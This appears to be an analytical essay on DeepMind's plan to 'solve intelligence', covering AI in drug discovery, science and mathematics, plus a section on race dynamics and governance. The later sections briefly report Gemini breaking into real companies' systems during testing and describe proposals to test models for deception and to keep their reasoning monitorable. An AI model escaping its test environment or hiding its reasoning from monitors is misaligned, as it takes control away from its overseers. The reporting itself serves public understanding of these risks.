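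The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster. Pfizer and BioNTech went from a first human dose to emergency authorisation in under eight months in 2020. The companies overlapped the trial phases, governments agreed in advance to buy doses, and the virus was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccine worked. These advantages had little to do with intelligence, and most diseases lack at least one of them. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease, for example, has to run until the patients on placebo have measurably declined.

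Hassabis's longer-term answer is a "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to predict what a treatment will do before it reaches a patient. If regulators came to trust such a model, it could replace some experiments and prevent many failures. But cell biology doesn't yet meet his own condition of having enough good data. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, said of the existing cellular data that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up", and that cleaning it up may not be possible. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told Fortune that laboratory work is "humbling".

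The promised drop in cost depends on the same changes. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that a drug might one day cost tens of millions of dollars, or even single millions, instead of billions. Salehizadeh says the most expensive stages are Phases II and III, and one large Phase III trial can cost tens of millions by itself. Fewer failures would cut the total a great deal, but probably not to that level unless trials also became smaller and cheaper.

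### Measured effects on science

The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, compared researchers who used AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and their structures tended to be less like those already known. Research that built on AlphaFold was also twice as likely to be cited in clinical papers. The tool therefore seems to have increased laboratory work rather than replaced it, which is a point in favour of Hassabis's idea of a root-node problem.

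A comparison like this cannot fully separate the effect of AlphaFold from the effect of the kind of laboratory that uses it, because ambitious, well-funded groups adopt new tools early and might have outperformed others anyway. A clinical citation shows only that a medical researcher found the work relevant, not that it led to a treatment.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and its follow-up papers engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues attribute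 this to AI drawing scientists toward areas with plenty of data.

The career figures have the same weakness as the AlphaFold comparison, since productive people may adopt AI sooner. The narrowing is harder to explain that way. Hassabis's conditions for choosing a problem would produce it, because a scientist who looks for large datasets and clear objectives will pass over questions that have neither. AlphaFold may be an exception, because its predictions cover many proteins that hardly anyone had studied. Most of the papers also predate today's general-purpose models, which don't need a new dataset for each problem, so the narrowing might weaken.

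*AI in Science* (September 2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times in a 45-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing, as Amdahl's law would predict.

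However, people are poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. The backlog figures are a little more believable because they are less favourable to AI, even though Google helped run the survey. But a backlog also grows when ideas become easier to produce and lower in quality.

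### Can thinking replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress mainly requires more intelligence. In his 2008 essay of that name, he argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the body ages just by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it, because the necessary facts are missing. Someone has to run the experiments, and many of them can go no faster than cells grow or people age.

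AlphaFold weakens Kelly's argument without refuting it. Its predictions replaced a great deal of laboratory work, but only because biologists had spent decades measuring the structures it learned from. Intelligence can get much more out of existing experiments, but how much depends on how regular the subject is. Proteins turned out to be very regular, but nobody knows yet whether whole cells, let alone patients, are too.

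Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of Kelly's case. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described several limits on the returns to intelligence. Cells and animals react at their own speed, data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. People and their laws also obstruct progress, and physics makes some things impossible. He still predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

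Amodei argues that intelligence finds ways around most of these limits over time. A better scientist designs experiments that answer more questions at once and invents instruments that produce missing data. Amodei also thinks that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need thousands of patients to distinguish a small effect from chance, but they can detect a large one quickly in a small trial. This is the best reply to the 12-year example, because better discovery could then shorten the other eight years too. Better discovery would help less with slow diseases or with rare side effects, which only show up when many people have taken a drug for a long time.

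The five to ten years start only once "powerful AI" exists, a condition that shorter versions of the prediction tend to omit. In September 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the prediction alongside news that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. In November, Amodei told investors in Anthropic's share offering that Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness could become "relics of the past" in less than ten years. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called Amodei's timeline for ending cancer impossible.

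"Impossible" is slightly too strong, because a drug that entered trials in 2027 and took the typical seven years would be ready in 2034. But it would have to be nearly finished today, work at the first attempt and reach almost everyone who needed it within two years. The same would have to happen for several diseases that biologists don't fully understand. Amodei's forecast depends on trials becoming much faster, and nobody has yet shown that AI can speed them up that much.

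### Problems with no agreed objective

The obstacles described so far are practical, such as time and missing data. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, rejects the idea that the world consists of problems waiting for solutions. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he attacked "solutionism", the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers before asking whether people agree on the question.

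In Hassabis's terms, many public problems have no objective function because people want different things. A city can use AI to find the bus timetable with the shortest average journey, but somebody first has to decide whether a rich commuter's ten minutes count as much as those of a night cleaner who lives far from the centre. More intelligence can show what people would lose under each choice, but it can't settle whose interests should come first, so whoever writes the objective has to make that decision.

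A problem can persist after its answer is known, even when the aim is obvious. Tuberculosis has been curable since the middle of the twentieth century and still kills more than a million people a year, mainly because diagnosis and months of antibiotics don't reliably reach poor patients. At Stanford, Hassabis gave the similar example of some diseases in poor countries that lack treatments because drug companies can't make money from them. His remedy is to make drug discovery so cheap that Isomorphic can earn its profits in rich countries and develop drugs for these diseases as philanthropy. He also pointed to AlphaFold, which gave researchers working on neglected diseases free protein structures to start from. Morozov's argument is compatible with this, since cheaper tools do help poor patients. But those patients would then depend on one company's generosity, and a different way of paying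 for drugs could help them without any advance in AI.

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave adds a historical reason for caution. *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) describes how people have long used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling others, including in colonies. "Solve everything else" leaves open who picks the problems and who approves the solutions, though the slogan doesn't state that the most intelligent party should decide for everyone.

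Morozov's criticism is strongest when the slogan is taken literally. Hassabis replies that he had science and medicine in mind, where people usually agree more about what counts as success. Amodei similarly concedes in his essay that he is much less confident that AI will favour peace and democracy than that it will cure diseases.

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, a correct answer may not be all that mathematicians want. In September 2026, before OpenAI's largest release of proofs, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

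The signatories have a stake in this, since mathematicians win medals by solving famous problems, but their distinction is real. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm may not care whether anyone understands the proof behind it, but a mathematician often values a proof for the ideas that others can reuse. AI companies could answer that a machine can also explain the proofs it finds, and they may be right. But the dispute is about what mathematics is for, so more correct proofs would not settle it.

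### Abundance, and who comes second

Hassabis accepts some of this criticism. Besides wishing for more AlphaFolds, he told the Stanford audience that the field has "got to stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer". He said that technology is only part of what is needed and that economists, social scientists and philosophers have to help work out the rest. He also said it would be wrong for the benefits to go to only a few companies or nations.

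His claims go well beyond science and medicine, though. He also expects AI to help with climate and energy. If developers get the technology right, he thinks people will be travelling to the stars and using the resources of the whole solar system within 10 to 30 years. In his view, the world would then be "non-zero sum" for the first time, meaning one person's gain would no longer have to be another's loss, and it would need a new economic system.

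Economists have good reason to object to the phrase "for the first time", because trade and vaccines already leave both sides better off. Plentiful energy and materials also wouldn't remove every conflict, because only one party can govern a country at a time and two people can't both own the same house by the sea. Abundance would make it cheaper to compensate the losers, but somebody would still have to decide to compensate them.

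At Stanford, Hassabis put the technology and its safety first, then the economics, and then the "even harder question" of meaning and purpose. Like DeepMind's two-step plan, this order leaves the argument over aims until after intelligence is solved. He seems uneasy about it, because in the same conversation he urged economists to start planning now and complained that the ones he talks to keep asking where AI's effects are in the GDP figures.

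## Whether the plan can be carried out safely

The safety objection to DeepMind's founding thesis is that it puts the most dangerous step, building AGI, first. An AGI running quickly and in many copies could be very hard to stop if it pursued the wrong goal. The benefits of step two depend on people being able to control what they built in step one. Leaving the argument over aims until after step one assumes that they will still have that control. A failed drug costs its investors money, but losing control of AGI might be impossible to undo.

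DeepMind's founders knew that AI could be dangerous. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that the safety and ethics of AI were something "we should all be thinking about very seriously".

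They answered the objection by arguing that someone would build AGI anyway, so it would be better if careful people built it first, since they could use their lead to slow down near the end. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, Hassabis said he had always imagined pausing as AGI got close, while the world's best scientists worked out exactly how the systems behaved.

### Why careful people end up racing

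This reply is weak because anyone can make it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2017 two of the other founders, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". In 2021 people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

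Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds AGI first, and its AI is safe with probability s. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the second-best team takes no precautions and the leader sets s equal to its lead in capability. A lead of 0.2 therefore gives a 20% chance that the winning AI is safe, and a lead of 0.05 gives a 5% chance.

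Real teams are less hostile than that, and safety work sometimes makes a product better. But the model shows how the founders' reply undermines itself, because every careful newcomer who catches up shrinks the lead that was supposed to allow caution. By August 2026 Google had no lead left. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, who ranked Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

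At Stanford, Hassabis described the race as a prisoners' dilemma, in which a developer that takes longer to make its model safe falls behind one that just releases its own. According to McDowell's transcript, he had worried about a race dynamic for 10 or 15 years. He mainly blames chatbots, which turned AI into a product that companies could improve with money and engineering. He is probably right that the race didn't depend on OpenAI alone, because chatbots became valuable enough to give other companies a reason to join.

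### The conditions of the 2014 sale

The founders also tried to limit what DeepMind's owner could do with AGI. When Google bought the company in 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. Hodson reported that a separate document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gave that board control of any future AGI. This was a major concession on paper, since Google might not be allowed to control the technology it was paying for.

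The board had little visible effect. Google never announced its members, and one of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it, so they would have been judging their own work. Bringing in outsiders carried a different risk, that they might support a competitor. Musk hosted a board meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2015, and a few months later he was backing one.

The military condition did not hold either. In 2018, after protests over a defence contract, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, Nolan reports, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned.

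*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, an essay on LessWrong, calls this a cautionary tale, because Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like it would happen. That fairly describes the founders' intentions. It is less clear whether Google broke the contract, because Google has never published the terms, and Gemini came from the merged laboratory, not the company Google bought in 2014.

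### Project Mario

The founders then sought a stronger governance structure. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes these talks under the name "Project Mario". DeepMind would have gained much more autonomy, under a board of three DeepMind members, three Alphabet members and three independents. If the two companies disagreed, either would have needed at least two independent votes for a majority, so neither Alphabet nor the founders could have forced a dangerous release alone.

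Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it, it ran on Google's computers, and it had lost about £477 million in 2019. A deal would have required Alphabet to keep funding the laboratory while giving up control of a technology it now considered central to its business. Instead of the nine-member board, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives oversaw DeepMind.

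The nine-member board might not have worked. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The independent members of Project Mario's board would have had the votes to stop a project, but Alphabet would still have had the money and the computers, and the staff could have moved to Google.

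### The merger with Google Brain

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This time, the mission's main protection was meant to be Hassabis himself, who became head of the combined laboratory. Google DeepMind (2023) also announced a Scientific Board to oversee research direction. Kavukcuoglu, then a DeepMind research leader, was to run the board, and its members were to come from across the merged groups, so outsiders had no vote.

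The merger gave Hassabis more influence over Google's products than Project Mario would have, but it tied his laboratory to Google's commercial deadlines. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google and DeepMind from controlling AGI, but ChatGPT, their most successful product, helped push the two companies closer together.

### Hassabis's slower alternative

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that this was far from the environment he had wanted. Given the choice, he would have built AGI in a research facility "perhaps like a CERN", the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund jointly. There, the best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas and made sure they understood each step. He said AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later", but patients wouldn't have had to wait for it, because researchers would have used parts of the work to build specialised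 systems for disease in the meantime, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold.

About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI ended all death on its first day, delaying it by ten years would allow about 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of the 8 billion people alive. Such a delay would still save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Ending all death at once is a very generous assumption, given how long drug trials take. If AGI prevented only a tenth of deaths during those years, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Specialised medicines would lower it further, and so would counting future generations. If Legg's range of 5% to 50% is even roughly right, ten well-used years could easily reduce the risk by enough to justify the delay.

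Getting everyone to wait is harder. CERN's members share their results easily because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value. AGI would have a great deal of both, so any member government would be tempted to take what it had learned and finish building AGI on its own. Governments would also have had to fund the facility in 2010, when even venture capitalists were confused by the idea.

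### Building tools instead of AGI

Hassabis's alternative still ends with AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, would stop before that point. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks developers can build systems with one or two of these, but that all three together make a system both able to replace people and hard to control. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train or run a model.

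Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president, makes a similar case for "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help people reach particular goals. He argues that these tools could provide nearly everything people hope to get from AGI, including cures.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a general system that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to choose experiments, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's next action is likely to cause harm.

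Specialised tools could probably deliver much of step two in medicine. In the 12-year example, a specialised tool that made discovery 12 times faster would save most of the time that an infinitely intelligent machine could save without shortening the trials.

However, Amodei's case for shorter trials relies on AI that can draw on many fields at once, and much of biology lacks the clean data that a specialised system needs. Hassabis complains that there are too few systems like AlphaFold. This is also a problem for Tegmark's argument, because even a laboratory that wanted to build specialised tools has produced few on that scale.

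The mathematics of 2026 is also evidence against relying on specialised systems, since most of it came from general-purpose models. But those models needed very little freedom to act in the outside world, so the work fits fairly well within Aguirre's limit of two properties out of three. A general system that mainly answers questions could probably achieve more of step two than a collection of specialised systems like AlphaFold, with less risk than a fully autonomous AGI.

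Keeping AI limited to answering questions would be difficult. A programmer can turn a question-answering system into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and repeating the process. A company that lets its AI run experiments will also tend to beat one that waits for a person to approve each step. A ban on autonomous systems would therefore have to restrain the same competitors who make it hard to slow down AGI development.

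### A testing body for frontier models

After trying to restrain Google, Hassabis turned in July 2026 to asking the United States to restrain every leading developer. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that the field was not giving itself "the time and space" to make AGI safe. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

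The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights are public. Developers would at first submit these models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. They would eventually write secret tests of their own so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

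This addresses the prisoners' dilemma, because a developer loses less by being careful if its competitors have to pass the same tests. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to be operating "before year-end".

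Industry would pay most of the body's costs and help write its first tests, so its staff would need to be unusually independent to fail a major funder's model. A review shortly before release could also come too late to prevent incidents during testing. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, as the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The proposed slowdown would cover development as well, but Hassabis did not explain what would trigger it or how anyone would check that companies complied.

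### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini. He became a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but nobody took over Hassabis's title of chief executive of DeepMind.

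Pichai and Hassabis's own explanation is that AGI is close and Hassabis should spend his time on it. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, they told staff that they had long been discussing a role devoted to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" and planned to put more effort into curing disease at Isomorphic. This is consistent with his July essay and what he has said about science for years.

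The other reading is that Google was responding to a bad year. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a company. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

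The two readings can both be true, since a company can give its founder the job he wants while also wanting someone else to run the products. The change may also have been smaller than it looked. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

Safety depends most on who could order a pause. Hassabis had been the mission's main protection since the merger, but he now advises, rather than manages, the people who build Gemini. In the memo announcing his new role, Pichai wrote that Google had "to accelerate all this work".

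### An institute and a call to slow down

The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September with Legg as its editor-in-chief, according to *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026). Its first essays included Hassabis's July proposal and a piece on the good society by Stephen Cave, the philosopher who had warned about using intelligence to justify power.

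The most practical essay on safety is by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two DeepMind safety researchers. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people look for signs of deception, but newer designs could do more of it internally. Shah and Dragan suggest either limiting how much step-by-step computation a model may do without leaving a readable trace, or requiring developers to show that a less readable model is just as easy to monitor.

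The DeepMind Institute can publish such ideas but cannot make Google adopt them. It states on its website that its essays are conversation starters and do not represent Google's official view. The 2014 ethics board was at least supposed to control AGI.

Four days before the launch, Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow down. A few days before that, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Hassabis responded to Amodei's call on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

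His support was consistent with his July proposal, but he no longer ran the team that would have to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the agreement among the four men didn't extend to the whole industry. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Less than four weeks after Altman agreed with Amodei, OpenAI published its October proofs and was working to release the model behind them.
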